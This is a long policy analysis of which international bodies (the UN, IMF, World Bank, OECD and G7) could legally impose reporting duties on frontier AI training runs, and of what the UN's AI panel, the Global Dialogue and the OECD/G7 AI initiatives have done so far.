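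Under Article IV, which is the basis for IMF surveillance, each member agrees to aim for orderly economic growth and reasonable price stability, and to avoid manipulating exchange rates to gain an unfair advantage. The IMF oversees compliance, and members must give it the information it needs and consult it when asked. Its strongest powers concern exchange rates, and the principles it applies must respect members' domestic social and political policies. IMF economists could therefore discuss an AI investment boom in a country review, but they would have no basis for supervising an AI laboratory.

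The legal basis of IMF conditionality is a short passage in Article V, which requires the Fund to adopt lending policies that help members solve their balance of payments problems (roughly, a shortage of foreign currency) and that provide "adequate safeguards" for its money. Programme conditions must serve those aims. A duty to report AI training runs would normally serve neither, though it might be relevant if a government had borrowed heavily to build data centres and could not repay. The condition would then apply to that borrower for the length of the programme. In November 2025 the Fund had 21 active programmes, the largest with Mexico, Argentina and Ukraine, according to the Congressional Research Service.

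The IMF's voting rules make a broader role for it unlikely without US support. Its 191 members share 5.502% of the votes equally, about 0.03% each, and receive the rest in proportion to their quotas. Ordinary decisions need a majority of the votes cast, some need 70% of the total, and the most important need 85%. The United States holds 16.49%, so the other members cannot reach 85% without it.

Changing IMF quotas also requires an 85% majority. Boston University analysts calculated that if the IMF reallocated all quotas strictly by its current formula, the US share would fall to 13.99% and the US would lose its veto, while China's share would rise from 6.08% to 13.84%. The analysts considered this reallocation unachievable in current negotiations. Under the Articles, a member's quota also cannot change without its consent.

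IMF management or an executive director could propose that the Fund request AI data under the reporting duty, and the Executive Board could approve this by a simple majority. The Board also interprets the Articles, subject to appeal to the governors, so it could read its power to request information broadly. However, the explicit protection for companies leaves little room for such a reading. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has also pressed the IMF and the World Bank to drop work he considers outside their core mandates (The National, 2026).

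The IMF can bar a member that breaks its obligations from borrowing. If the member persists, members with 70% of the votes can suspend its voting rights, and a majority of governors with 85% of the votes can eventually force it to leave. The other members could in theory suspend US voting rights, but that would take about 84% of their combined votes. A government that dislikes a new demand can also leave, and its withdrawal takes effect on the day the IMF receives notice.

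### The World Bank: contracts with borrowers

The World Bank has no general power to make rules for its members and acts mainly through the contracts it signs. The Government of Canada's *Bretton Woods and Related Agreements Act* (1985) reproduces the founding Articles of the IBRD, the Bank's lending arm for middle-income countries. Under these Articles, the Bank can lend to governments, and to businesses if the government, its central bank or a similar agency guarantees repayment. It must normally lend for specific projects, and only when the borrower could not get reasonable terms elsewhere. It must also ensure that the money goes to the agreed purpose.

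If a government wanted to borrow from the World Bank for a national data centre, Bank staff could propose a clause requiring the government, and any company running the centre, to report large training runs there. The Bank's directors could approve the project with half of the votes. The clause would bind that borrower for that project, and the Bank could stop paying out the loan if the borrower broke it.

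Under Article IV, Section 10 of the World Bank's *IBRD Articles of Agreement*, the Bank and its officers may not interfere in a member's political affairs, and "only economic considerations shall be relevant to their decisions". A reporting clause in a data centre loan might be allowed if it protected the loan, for example by reducing the chance that misuse would force the data centre to close. The Bank would find it much harder to justify a clause meant to slow a country's AI programme or to prevent a catastrophe elsewhere.

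The ban may not be absolute. A World Bank paper on governance lists political considerations that might be relevant because of their direct economic effect or because of binding international obligations. Under the second exception, if a treaty or a Security Council resolution already required a borrower to report AI training runs, the Bank would have a better legal argument for considering a failure to report. Article 48 of the UN Charter also supports this argument, because it requires UN members to carry out Council decisions both directly and through the international agencies they belong to.

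The Bank can also penalise companies by barring them from its projects for fraud, corruption or obstruction. By June 2026 it had debarred more than 1,460 companies and individuals, 381 of them from China, according to the Congressional Research Service. In April 2025 the Bank barred a Chinese construction company for 18 months for not handing over documents it had requested. An AI company that hid training runs in a Bank-funded data centre could face a similar ban. The leading AI laboratories do not depend on Bank contracts, though, so the threat would mostly affect builders and local operators.

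If a government fails to meet its obligations to the World Bank, a majority of governors holding a majority of the votes can suspend its membership, which ends after a year unless they restore it. This threat matters less and less to China, where World Bank and Asian Development Bank financing fell from $4.3 billion in 2020 to $2 billion in 2025.

### The OECD: binding rules for members that agree

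The OECD's *Text of the Convention on the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development* (1960) allows the organisation, under Article 5, to take Decisions, which bind all members unless otherwise provided, and to make Recommendations, which are not binding. The OECD can also sign agreements with members, other states and international organisations. Article 3 commits members to supplying the information the OECD needs for its tasks.

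Article 6 of the OECD Convention greatly limits the organisation's power to bind its members. Decisions and Recommendations need the mutual agreement of all 38 members, unless they unanimously choose another rule for a special case. Any member can therefore block a proposal. A member that doesn't want to block a Decision or follow it can abstain, and the Decision then applies only to the others. A member that votes for a Decision is not bound by it until it has completed its own constitutional procedures, which may include a vote in parliament.

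An OECD Decision on training runs would be legally straightforward. A member government or the Secretary-General could propose it to the Council, and it would need no new treaty. If all the members agreed, it would cover the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and several other countries with advanced AI companies, which would apply it to those companies through national law.

The OECD's 1977 *Decision of the Council* on the dumping of radioactive waste at sea set up a system of consultation and surveillance for participating countries. The Council specified that it was not encouraging such dumping. An AI reporting scheme could similarly make large training runs visible without approving or banning them.

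China would be outside the scheme unless it signed a separate agreement with the OECD. The Convention does not provide for fining members, suspending their voting rights or expelling them, so under the Convention the other members could only criticise a government that failed to report. Any country can also leave with 12 months' notice.

### The G7: political promises and national laws

The G7 has no charter and therefore no legal powers, so it cannot adopt a binding decision or sign a treaty in its own name. It also has no staff or budget of its own with which to receive and check reports. The country holding the presidency could do that work for a year, but would then have to hand over the files to the next government. A lasting reporting scheme would need a secretariat somewhere else.

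Any G7 member could propose that the seven countries report large training runs to one another. The leaders would have to agree by consensus, and their promise would be political, not legally binding. A government that broke it would face criticism and perhaps exclusion from meetings, as Russia did in 2014. The promise would bind companies only in countries that turned it into national law.

Those laws could still be powerful because the G7 governments have authority over many of the leading AI companies and could require any foreign company selling in their markets to report as well. Three of the seven are permanent members of the Security Council, and all of them belong to the OECD. A G7 agreement could therefore be a useful start towards a wider rule, although China could refuse to join and could veto any attempt to impose it through the Security Council.

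### Four routes to new authority

None of the five bodies could impose a reporting duty on the United States and China against their will. Governments could give one of these bodies, or a new organisation, more authority by amending a founding treaty, negotiating a new treaty, creating a specialised agency of the UN, or using a treaty to delegate tasks to an existing body.

An amendment would change a body's powers directly. The table shows what each founding treaty requires, with numbers based on current membership.

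| Body | Who adopts the amendment | Acceptances needed | Who can block it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN | Two thirds of General Assembly members (129) | Ratification by two thirds of members (129), including all five permanent members of the Security Council | Each of the five permanent members |
| IMF | Board of Governors | Three fifths of members (115) holding 85% of the votes | United States |
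| World Bank (IBRD) | Board of Governors | Three fifths of members (114) holding 85% of the votes | United States |
| OECD | No amendment clause | All 38 members, to change the rules for everyone | Any member |
| G7 | No founding treaty | None | Not applicable |

At the UN, the IMF and the World Bank, an amendment binds every member once it takes effect, even those that opposed it, which helps explain why the thresholds for amendment are high. UN members have amended the Charter only to enlarge the Security Council and the Economic and Social Council and to adjust voting rules. The Security Council's enlargement from 11 to 15 members took effect in August 1965, about 20 months after the General Assembly voted for it in December 1963.

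IMF members have amended their Articles seven times, according to the IMF's *Articles of Agreement of the International Monetary Fund* (1944). The latest amendment, which reformed the Executive Board, dates from December 2010 but took effect only in January 2016. It needed acceptance by 113 members with 85% of the votes, a share that members could not reach without the United States, where Congress approved the amendment only in December 2015. By the time it took effect, 149 members with 94.04% of the votes had accepted it, according to the IMF's *Acceptances of the Proposed Amendment of the Articles of Agreement* (2017).

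Another IMF reform is stuck at the same point. The governors approved a large quota increase in 2023, and both the Biden and Trump administrations asked Congress to authorise the US part, but the increase had not taken effect by April 2026. A US administration's support may therefore not be enough, even for a reform within the IMF's traditional work.

A new treaty avoids these vetoes but binds only the states that join it. Negotiators can choose how many ratifications bring it into force, and this threshold differed among the existing bodies. The UN Charter required ratification by the five permanent members and a majority of the other signatories. The IMF's Articles required governments with 65% of the quotas to join, and the OECD Convention could enter into force with 15 of its 20 signatories.

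An AI treaty could borrow from the first two by taking effect only once the United States, China and states hosting a fixed share of the world's AI compute had ratified it. Early members would then not have to restrict their own companies while the largest laboratories remained unrestricted. But either the United States or China could keep the treaty from taking effect by not ratifying it. In the United States, ratification normally requires the support of two thirds of the senators voting.

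Governments could also create an AI organisation and make it a specialised agency of the UN. Article 59 of the Charter allows the UN to start the negotiations, but the agency would still need its own treaty, and its founders would decide how many ratifications the treaty needed to take effect. The Economic and Social Council would then negotiate an agreement with the agency, which the General Assembly would have to approve. The agreement would allow the UN to coordinate the agency's work through recommendations, but it would not add to the agency's powers over states. The Charter describes specialised agencies as working in economic, social, cultural, educational, health and related fields, which fits an organisation that trains regulators better than one that inspects military data centres.

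Delegation by treaty would use existing staff and procedures. The treaty would again need however many ratifications its negotiators chose, and the body would have to accept the task under its own rules. That would take the Council's agreement at the OECD and probably a General Assembly resolution at the UN, with a two-thirds vote for any money from the UN's regular budget. One model is an OECD convention on nuclear energy, which placed certain nuclear facilities under a "security control" and let a nuclear agency's steering committee make some exceptions for exported material.

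The IMF and the World Bank have less freedom to accept new tasks. Their Articles require them to cooperate with other international organisations, but any arrangement that would modify the Articles requires an amendment. On request, the IMF can provide technical services that fit its purposes, including managing money that members contribute, but these services cannot impose a duty on any member without that member's consent. The IMF might therefore be able to hold money for an AI treaty, but it could not enforce the treaty.

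A treaty could also let its parties refer violations to the Security Council, but it could not remove the veto, because only a Charter amendment can change the Council's voting rules.

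## The UN's record on AI

Since 2023 the UN has commissioned a report on AI from outside experts, created a scientific panel and a yearly conference on the subject, and debated it in the Security Council. So far it has not used any of the binding authority that the Charter allows, and none of these steps has imposed a duty on a state or a company.

### The Advisory Body's report of 2024

Secretary-General António Guterres set up the High-level Advisory Body on AI in October 2023. Its members came from governments, companies, universities and civil society and served in a personal capacity. They consulted more than 500 experts in 18 specialist sessions and published their final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024.

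*Governing AI for Humanity*, the 2024 report of the UN's advisory body on AI, based much of its case for UN involvement on the number of countries left out of other initiatives. It examined seven international AI initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD's AI principles and a G7 ministers' statement. The G7 countries had joined all seven, while 118 countries, mostly poorer ones, had joined none. This is a good argument for giving more governments a voice, but a weaker one for putting the UN in charge of limits on frontier AI, since few of those 118 countries could affect what the leading laboratories do.

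The Advisory Body made seven recommendations. It proposed an international scientific panel that would publish an annual report, quarterly digests and extra reports when new risks emerged. Governments would meet twice a year for a policy dialogue, where they could voluntarily share information about serious AI incidents. A standards exchange would keep a register of definitions and tests, because standards bodies had no agreed meaning for terms as basic as "safety". The other four recommendations were a network of training centres, a global fund for AI, a framework for sharing training data, and an AI office in the UN Secretariat.

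The AI office would have been small, with some staff borrowed from other UN agencies, and would have concentrated on civilian uses of AI. It would have reported to the Secretary-General and advised him, and supported the panel, the dialogue and the other new schemes. It would have had no power over governments or laboratories. The Advisory Body suggested that the dialogue begin with risk thresholds and safety frameworks in different countries, topics close to those of an AI control regime.

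The Advisory Body also considered an international agency that could monitor AI, verify compliance and enforce rules, but did not recommend one. It concluded from its consultations that no one had yet made the case for such powers, and that governments had little interest in "an expensive new organization". It also limited itself to what the UN could realistically achieve within a year.

The Advisory Body doubted that existing agencies offered a good model. The IAEA deals with specific materials and with weapons that are expensive to build and hard to hide, whereas the Advisory Body expected AI weapons to be cheap and easy to hide. Aviation and shipping regulators can easily tell civilian craft from military ones, but it is much harder to separate civilian and military uses of a general-purpose AI model. The Advisory Body found two financial bodies, the FATF and the Financial Stability Board,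 more promising because they influence governments without a treaty.

These are reasonable objections to copying the IAEA, but governments' lack of interest shows only that an agency was unlikely in 2024. The Advisory Body accepted that its judgement could change. It named developments that might justify a stronger institution, such as the prospect of AI systems that no one could control or contain, and warned that a response might come too late if governments waited for a threat to appear. Chesterman and Hall now want governments to start building an agency.

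### What resolution 79/325 created

UN members agreed in September 2024 to create the panel and the dialogue as part of the Global Digital Compact, a wider agreement on technology. They took another eleven months to settle how the two would work, and the General Assembly adopted *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), better known as resolution 79/325, by consensus on 26 August 2025. The resolution took up only those two of the Advisory Body's seven recommendations.

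The Scientific Panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General recommends them and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff cannot join. Each year the Panel publishes one summary report, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The Panel can therefore say that a type of AI system is dangerous, but it is not supposed to tell governments to ban it. It can also publish shorter briefs on particular topics and update the Assembly up to twice a year.

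The Panel's task is to assess existing research. The resolution gives it no right to test AI models, visit laboratories or demand documents, so it is poorly placed to detect the triggers that the Advisory Body described. For example, the Panel might learn that a laboratory had lost control of a system only after the laboratory or someone else published the fact.

The Global Dialogue meets alongside another UN event for up to two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York. Governments, companies, researchers and campaigners can take part. Two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, choose the main topics and write a summary. Under the resolution, the Dialogue is a place to discuss cooperation and share good practice, and it has no power to adopt rules.

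Both bodies are limited to non-military AI. This probably made agreement easier, but the same frontier model can be used by an army and a hospital, and a government could call a data centre military to keep it out of the discussion. A cap on training runs that exempted military AI would have little value.

The resolution allows the Assembly to decide whether to continue the two bodies when it reviews the Global Digital Compact at its 82nd session, which opens in September 2027. Until then, the Secretariat must support them from existing resources plus voluntary contributions.

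### What negotiators removed

Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations and published several drafts between March and July 2025. The first draft gave the Panel two tiers (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025, *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*). The Assembly would have elected a 40-member advisory committee, and the Secretary-General would have appointed 20 experts to oversee the reports. By June the negotiators had merged the two into a single panel of 40.

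The table compares the June draft, in the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities*, with the text that the Assembly adopted in August.

| Subject | Draft of June 2025 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts of interest | Encouraged candidates to disclose them | Requires candidates and members to disclose them |
| Members from one country or employer | No limit | Two at most |
| Updates to the Assembly | Once a year | Up to twice a year |
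| Military AI | Noted that the Compact is non-military | Explicitly excludes it from the work of both bodies |
| AI in the 2027 review of the Compact | A "substantive chapter" on AI governance | Consultations on priority areas, as an input to the review |
| Future of the two bodies | The review "shall" cover them | The Assembly "may" decide whether they continue |

The final text did more to protect the Panel's independence, but the negotiators had raised and then lowered their political ambitions. The draft of 24 June envisaged a General Assembly resolution on AI governance, according to *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel* (2025) by CADE, a civil society project on digital policy. That proved contentious, and the draft of 17 July replaced it with a declaration to be negotiated by governments. The final text only requires the co-chairs of the second Dialogue to consult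 governments in order "to agree on common understandings".

The resolution and the declaration would both have been non-binding, but either would have required governments to negotiate and endorse a text, and a later treaty could have built on its wording. Consultations make it easier for governments to keep their disagreements vague.

### A yearly report without government approval

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the Panel, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* about it. The Assembly appointed the 40 members in February 2026, and they first met on 3 March. They chose as co-chairs Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner.

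The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first assessment, the *Preliminary Report*, four months later, on 1 July. According to the page introducing the report, its central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The Panel also described a dilemma for governments, which need good evidence before they act but may be too late if they wait until the evidence is clear. The report covers seven areas, from AI science and the economy to human rights and security. The Panel has since begun to publish briefs, including one on 22 November that encourages countries to test AI systems in their own languages, because many models perform worse and can be less safe outside the major languages.

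The IPCC works much more slowly than the UN's AI panel, taking six to seven years to complete an assessment. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, compares the two bodies in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Governments help choose the questions for an IPCC assessment, review the drafts and approve the summary for policymakers, while scientists keep control of the evidence. A plenary of all member states also sets the rules for conflicts of interest, decision-making and preparing reports.

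The Panel has no such plenary, and the UN does not review or approve its findings. Resolution 79/325 also did not settle how the Panel would get its rules of procedure. Oweke writes that governments could not agree on detailed principles and adopted a vague text out of political expediency. Developing countries had wanted governments to have a modest role in guiding the Panel's administration and a larger one in nominating experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence.

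A six-year cycle would be useless for frontier AI because reports would describe models that had disappeared years before publication. Government approval is also becoming harder to get at the IPCC as climate change grows more political. But a government that has accepted a summary line by line can't easily dismiss it later, whereas the United States or China could reject the AI Panel's findings without contradicting anything it had signed. The AI Panel's shorter process also gives outside scientists less time to find mistakes, particularly in the briefs, which Oweke notes receive less scrutiny than the annual reports.

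Morse and colleagues had proposed a compromise in which a council of 40 member states would approve each annual report, by a two-thirds majority if it could not reach consensus. A government that disagreed could add a footnote, but changing the text would also require two thirds of the council. This would have given the reports more political weight without letting one country block them, but it would also have let two thirds of the council rewrite a scientific finding they disliked. The negotiators chose greater independence, which suits a body that gives early warnings. If states later want to base a binding threshold on the Panel's work, they will probably need a further step in which governments accept the evidence.

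### The first Global Dialogue

The Panel presented its report in Geneva on 6 July 2026, at the start of the first Global Dialogue. Delegations from 163 countries attended, including more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Guterres later said that 111 of these countries had never taken part in a discussion of AI. By that measure, the Dialogue closed much of the gap that the Advisory Body had identified.

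The formal outcome was an 18-page summary, which the co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published on 8 September. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a short account from the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, lists four areas of "emerging convergence":

- AI could do much for development, but countries need the capacity to use and govern it as well as access to it.
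- Large gaps remain in computing power, data, skills and institutions, and closing them will take sustained investment.
- Governments should respect human rights, and protect children in particular, throughout the life of an AI system.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a good place to bring them together.

None of this commits a government to a policy, and nothing on the list concerns limits on frontier AI. The co-chairs recorded that views still differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms" of AI governance, which leaves open what an AI control regime would cover and who would run it.

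Even on human rights, governments may agree less than they appear to. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an article by three legal scholars on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, compares the governments' statements. The EU, Australia and Uruguay called for AI grounded in human rights law. The joint statement of the Group of 77 and China, which speaks for most developing countries, did not mention human rights, and neither did those of Japan and Türkiye. These omissions suggest different priorities, but not necessarily opposition, since the speeches were short.

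The three scholars found that governments often called for some coordination of rules but offered few ideas about which forum should keep AI from endangering peace and security. They considered access to AI for every country the theme most likely to produce commitments. This supports a UN role in sharing AI's benefits more than in setting limits.

New York University's Center on International Cooperation proposed six outcomes for the Dialogue, including a common framework for evaluating frontier AI, in its *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026). It expected them to take two Dialogues, so the first meeting's shortfall does not prove that the plan has failed. In the centre's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), researcher Joris de Mooij argues that the UN draws its legitimacy from including every country, but that this breadth makes it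 hard to agree on more than the minimum all of them will accept.

### The Security Council has debated AI without binding anyone

The Security Council could in principle avoid that problem, because far fewer states have to agree. It can also discuss military AI, which the Panel and the Dialogue cannot. But its formal meetings on AI in July 2023, December 2024 and September 2025 ended without a decision. Its members also discussed AI in April 2025, at an informal meeting that had no power to make decisions.

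AI came up again on 11 September 2026, when the Council marked 25 years since the attacks that led to Resolution 1373, one of the two main precedents for a general Council rule on AI. According to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026), the members were preparing to adopt a presidential statement on terrorism after reportedly tense talks over how it should describe new technologies and particular groups. A presidential statement needs the agreement of all 15 members and normally creates no legal duties. All the members recognise the threat of terrorism, so their difficulty in wording even a weak text on it suggests that a binding rule on frontier AI would be hard to agree.

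The Council returned to the subject on 24 November with an open debate on resolving conflicts in an era of rapid technological change. Guterres said that commercial interests and rivalry between states had set off an uncontrolled AI race, and that the countries with the greatest AI capabilities had the greatest responsibility. He warned against connecting AI to the command of nuclear weapons and repeated his call for a treaty on autonomous weapons. Xinhua's account mentions no resolution or other decision, and Guterres does not appear to have asked the Council to impose any rule itself.

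No one is known to have put a binding text on AI to a vote in the Council, so the lack of decisions does not show that the Council could never act. It suggests that no member saw enough support to make trying worthwhile.

### Rivalry among UN bodies

Many parts of the UN already work on AI. The ITU deals with technical standards, UNESCO with ethics, the human rights office with abuses, and the disarmament office with military systems. Others cover AI in their own fields, such as health, labour or intellectual property. The Advisory Body found that none of them had a mandate for the whole subject, so it wanted a central AI office to act as "glue".

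Oweke writes that these bodies' mandates on AI and digital policy often clash, and that shrinking donations encourage them to compete. He says they fight over mandates, lobby governments to strengthen their own role at the expense of other UN bodies, and interpret rules and procedures to suit themselves. This is the view of one negotiator, who was not neutral but saw the process from the inside. The behavior he describes is an example of what Roberts and colleagues call second-order cooperation problems.

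The rivalry affected the design of the Panel. Oweke reports that governments wanted the UN to provide only administrative and logistical help. They were also unwilling to give the secretariat to the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, so the resolution asks the Secretary-General to draw on the whole UN system, including a working group of its agencies on AI. In practice, that office now coordinates the Panel's secretariat, which includes staff from the ITU and UNESCO. The arrangement brings in several kinds of expertise, but it looks more like a compromise between rival bodies than the single office the Advisory Body had in mind.

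For a panel that publishes one report a year, this may cause little harm beyond some duplicated effort. A reporting scheme for large training runs would be more sensitive, because companies and governments would want to know who held their data and who would be responsible for a leak. The Assembly would have to put one office in charge, and several would probably compete for the job.

### Guterres's call for a framework within a year

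The number of leaders who raised concerns about AI at the Assembly's main gathering of leaders rose from three in 2017 to 135 in 2026, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). On 23 November, the UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, where Guterres called on member states to develop a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework" within a year.

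allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), a reprint of the UN's own news report, sets out what he wanted it to include. Countries would agree on shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, clear standards and basic transparency requirements. Advanced models would undergo independent evaluation and oversight, and poorer countries would get help to apply the rules. Guterres also asked for more openness about serious incidents and near misses, so that countries could learn from one another.

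Independent oversight is the most ambitious item and goes beyond anything the UN can do now. Guterres's reasons come close to the first of the Advisory Body's triggers, since he spoke of AI systems behaving in ways that even their developers had not always anticipated. But he did not propose a cap on training runs or penalties for breaking the rules, and his list leaves open who would carry out the evaluations and whether a company could refuse.

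Other speakers looked outside the UN for ways to influence AI companies. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wanted governments to be able to cut off a company's AI models in an emergency, and said this should be a condition of buying them. President Emmanuel Macron of France said that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call, a declaration on AI security, before entering a market. Governments of large markets could impose such terms alone, but a small country like Barbados would have much less bargaining power unless many others made the same demand.

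The one-year deadline has no legal force, because the Secretary-General cannot make states negotiate. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to pursue the idea. The most obvious route is the process that resolution 79/325 created. In October 2026 the President of the Assembly appointed the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea as co-chairs of the second Dialogue, which will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027 and draw on the Panel's next annual report.

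Unlike the first pair, these co-chairs must consult governments and seek common understandings on priority areas for AI governance, which will feed into the review of the Global Digital Compact. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) puts that review in September 2027, about two months before Guterres's deadline. If the consultations go well, governments could include an outline of the framework in the review's outcome.

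The Dialogue's co-chairs have a mandate to find common ground on priorities, not to draft rules, and the Dialogue cannot deal with military AI. The General Assembly could get around both limits by passing a new resolution to start separate negotiations with a wider scope. The United States and China could not veto the resolution, but they could refuse to join the negotiations.

UN members took eleven months to agree on the details of a panel and a conference that they had already decided to create, neither of which has power over anyone. This pace suggests that a non-binding framework with common testing methods and voluntary incident reports could be ready by November 2027. A treaty giving inspectors access to frontier laboratories almost certainly could not be ready by then, and it would still need to be ratified.

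## The record of the OECD, G7, IMF and World Bank on AI

When the UN created its Scientific Panel in August 2025, the OECD's AI principles were already six years old, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft had published reports through a voluntary G7 scheme on how they manage risk. The IMF and the World Bank approach AI as an economic issue. IMF staff study how it may affect jobs, growth and banks, while the World Bank focuses mainly on helping poorer countries use it. None of the four bodies has yet imposed binding requirements on frontier AI developers.

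### The OECD AI Principles

The OECD Council adopted its Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence on 22 May 2019. It was the first intergovernmental standard on AI, according to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Five of its ten principles describe trustworthy AI. Systems should benefit people, respect human rights and democratic values, be open enough for people to understand and challenge their results, and work safely, and someone should be answerable for them. Under the other five, governments should fund research, support the infrastructure that AI needs, adapt their rules, prepare workers and cooperate with each other.

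The Recommendation is not binding, and countries outside the OECD can sign up to it. White & Case's *AI Watch* counted 46 governments that had signed up in July 2021, and the OECD's *Evolving with innovation* gives a total of 47 jurisdictions in 2024, including the European Union. China has not signed up.

The principles reached China in a weaker form. In June 2019, a month after the OECD vote, the leaders of the G20, which includes China and Russia, met in Osaka and welcomed a set of AI principles drawn from the Recommendation. But welcoming a text is easy for a government, and the G20 has no staff to check what its members did afterwards.

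The OECD has had more influence on national law through its definitions. The Council revised the Recommendation in November 2023 to update its definition of an AI system, and the EU's AI Act, adopted the following year, uses almost the same wording. The OECD cannot fine anyone, but its definition helps determine which companies the EU can fine under the Act. An AI treaty could also borrow the definition, but it would need a much narrower one for frontier AI, since the OECD's also covers spam filters.

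Ministers revised the principles again in May 2024 to address general-purpose and generative AI, adding more on safety, privacy, intellectual property and false information. The revision also calls for ways to override, repair or safely retire a system that risks causing undue harm. This principle comes closest to the purpose of an AI control regime, but it leaves governments and companies to decide when a system has become that dangerous.

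The OECD follows up on the Recommendation mainly by reporting, so a government that has done nothing risks some embarrassment. In 2024, for example, it gave ministers an assessment of how governments had applied the Recommendation and whether it was still relevant (OECD, 2024).

### Tracking policies and incidents

The OECD also runs several public databases. Its AI Policy Observatory brings together national strategies, laws and statistics, so officials drafting rules can see what other countries have tried. A new AI Index will compare countries' research, investment, talent, adoption and policy. The OECD has published the index's method and plans to release the interactive version in late 2026.

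The Incidents and Hazards Monitor draws on news coverage from around the world, so it is cheap to run and does not depend on what companies choose to report. But it misses anything journalists do not hear about, which probably includes most failures inside laboratories. The number of incidents it records can also rise because newspapers write more about AI.

In February 2025 the OECD published a proposed common format for incident reports. If governments adopted it, they could collect comparable facts about incidents, including those that never reached the news. This would help with the openness about incidents and near misses that Guterres asked for in November 2026.

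The OECD's current work plan includes live data on AI compute capacity. This data could help a future inspectorate see which countries can host very large training runs, but not whether one had taken place.

### How the Global Partnership on AI lost its independence

The OECD's experience with the Global Partnership on AI is a warning for anyone designing a new body. The partnership began as a Canadian plan for an International Panel on AI, similar to the IPCC. France co-sponsored the plan, and the two countries presented it to the other G7 leaders at Biarritz in 2019. Every member except the United States supported it, according to Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024).

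The United States joined the partnership in 2020, partly to influence it and partly to build a coalition that would isolate China. Its name changed because the first Trump administration wanted no association with the IPCC or climate change. It started with 15 members and had 29 four years later.

Canada and France kept control of the partnership's work. Their national centres in Montreal and Paris organised all the expert groups. Other members felt little ownership, and outside experts had no clear way to contribute. Even the OECD, which hosted the partnership's secretariat, had little influence on the substance.

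This structure also made it hard to raise money. Governments can fund an international organisation fairly easily, but Brookings notes that it is nearly impossible for them to fund another government's research centre. The founders had attracted members by suggesting that contributions would be minimal, voluntary or in kind. The partnership never had a stable budget, and its staff changed often.

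Members and experts also disagreed about the partnership's purpose. Many experts had joined expecting to recommend policies, but the United States and some large European countries insisted that governments should handle policy elsewhere and that the partnership should build practical tools. Meanwhile, the OECD's own experts were producing definitions, a way to classify AI systems and early work on incidents, all of which governments could use.

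In July 2024 the OECD announced that the Global Partnership on AI would merge with its own AI work. The combined group has 44 member countries, six of them outside the OECD, and can draw on the OECD's assessed dues as well as voluntary contributions. China is still not a member. Brookings predicted that the merger would solve the problems of control, money and purpose, but it made that prediction only two months after the announcement.

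Its account of what went wrong is persuasive and also matters for stricter proposals. Smaller members might feel just as little ownership of the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose, since the United States and China would lead it. But those two countries have most of the frontier laboratories, so the others would have a stronger reason to tolerate it.

### The Hiroshima code and its reports

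Of the four bodies, the G7 has come closest to dealing directly with frontier developers. Its leaders launched the Hiroshima AI Process in May 2023 and endorsed a voluntary code of conduct that October. CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process* lists the code's 11 actions for developers, which include identifying and reducing risks, watching for weaknesses after release, reporting publicly on their systems, sharing information, securing their models, helping users recognise AI-generated content and investing in safety research. The code sets no numerical limit on training runs and does not require a licence.

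In March 2024 G7 ministers asked the OECD to find a way to monitor how companies applied the code. The OECD tested a questionnaire with 20 organisations from 10 countries, then opened the reporting framework in February 2025. The first version had 39 questions in seven sections, including risk assessment, security and internal governance.

The first round produced 25 reports. The OECD launched a simpler version 2.0 in May 2026, with separate questions for model developers, application developers and users. By the end of November, organisations had published 35 reports under the new version, according to the OECD's public register.

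Only a few of these reports come from companies that build frontier AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft reported in both rounds. The 35 also include the operator of the Paris metro and a preparatory school in South Korea. France has the most reports with ten, followed by Japan with eight and the United States with seven. The register does not list Meta, xAI or any Chinese developer.

More than 50 organisations promised in May to use version 2.0 of the reporting framework, according to the OECD (2026), but fewer than half were in the register six months later. Amazon, which had reported in 2025, and the French developer Mistral were among those missing. The framework accepts reports at any time, so they may just be late, but a company that never reports will face no penalty.

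Chinese developers face an additional obstacle. Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) explain in *The HAIP Reporting Framework* that, to take part, organisations must be based in a member country of the OECD or the Global Partnership, or in a place that has signed up to the OECD's AI Recommendation. China meets none of these conditions, so a laboratory based only in China could not take part.

### What companies disclosed and what nobody checks

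The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* summarises the reports of the first 20 participants. Many said they tested their systems by attacking them, known as red teaming. Developers of highly capable models described thresholds at which a new ability would trigger extra safeguards. Companies also reported releasing systems in stages, filtering training data and preparing plans for incidents. Larger firms were trying out watermarks and other ways to trace AI-generated content, but few had put them into wide use.

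The companies' reports help show what companies consider normal practice, but they are much less useful for judging whether a particular system is safe. Bogen and colleagues reviewed 24 reports, surveyed people who work on AI (110 responded) and interviewed some of those involved. They found that most answers were general and hard to verify. Companies described their safety tests but rarely gave error rates or other results, and they often failed to separate what they already did from what they planned to do.

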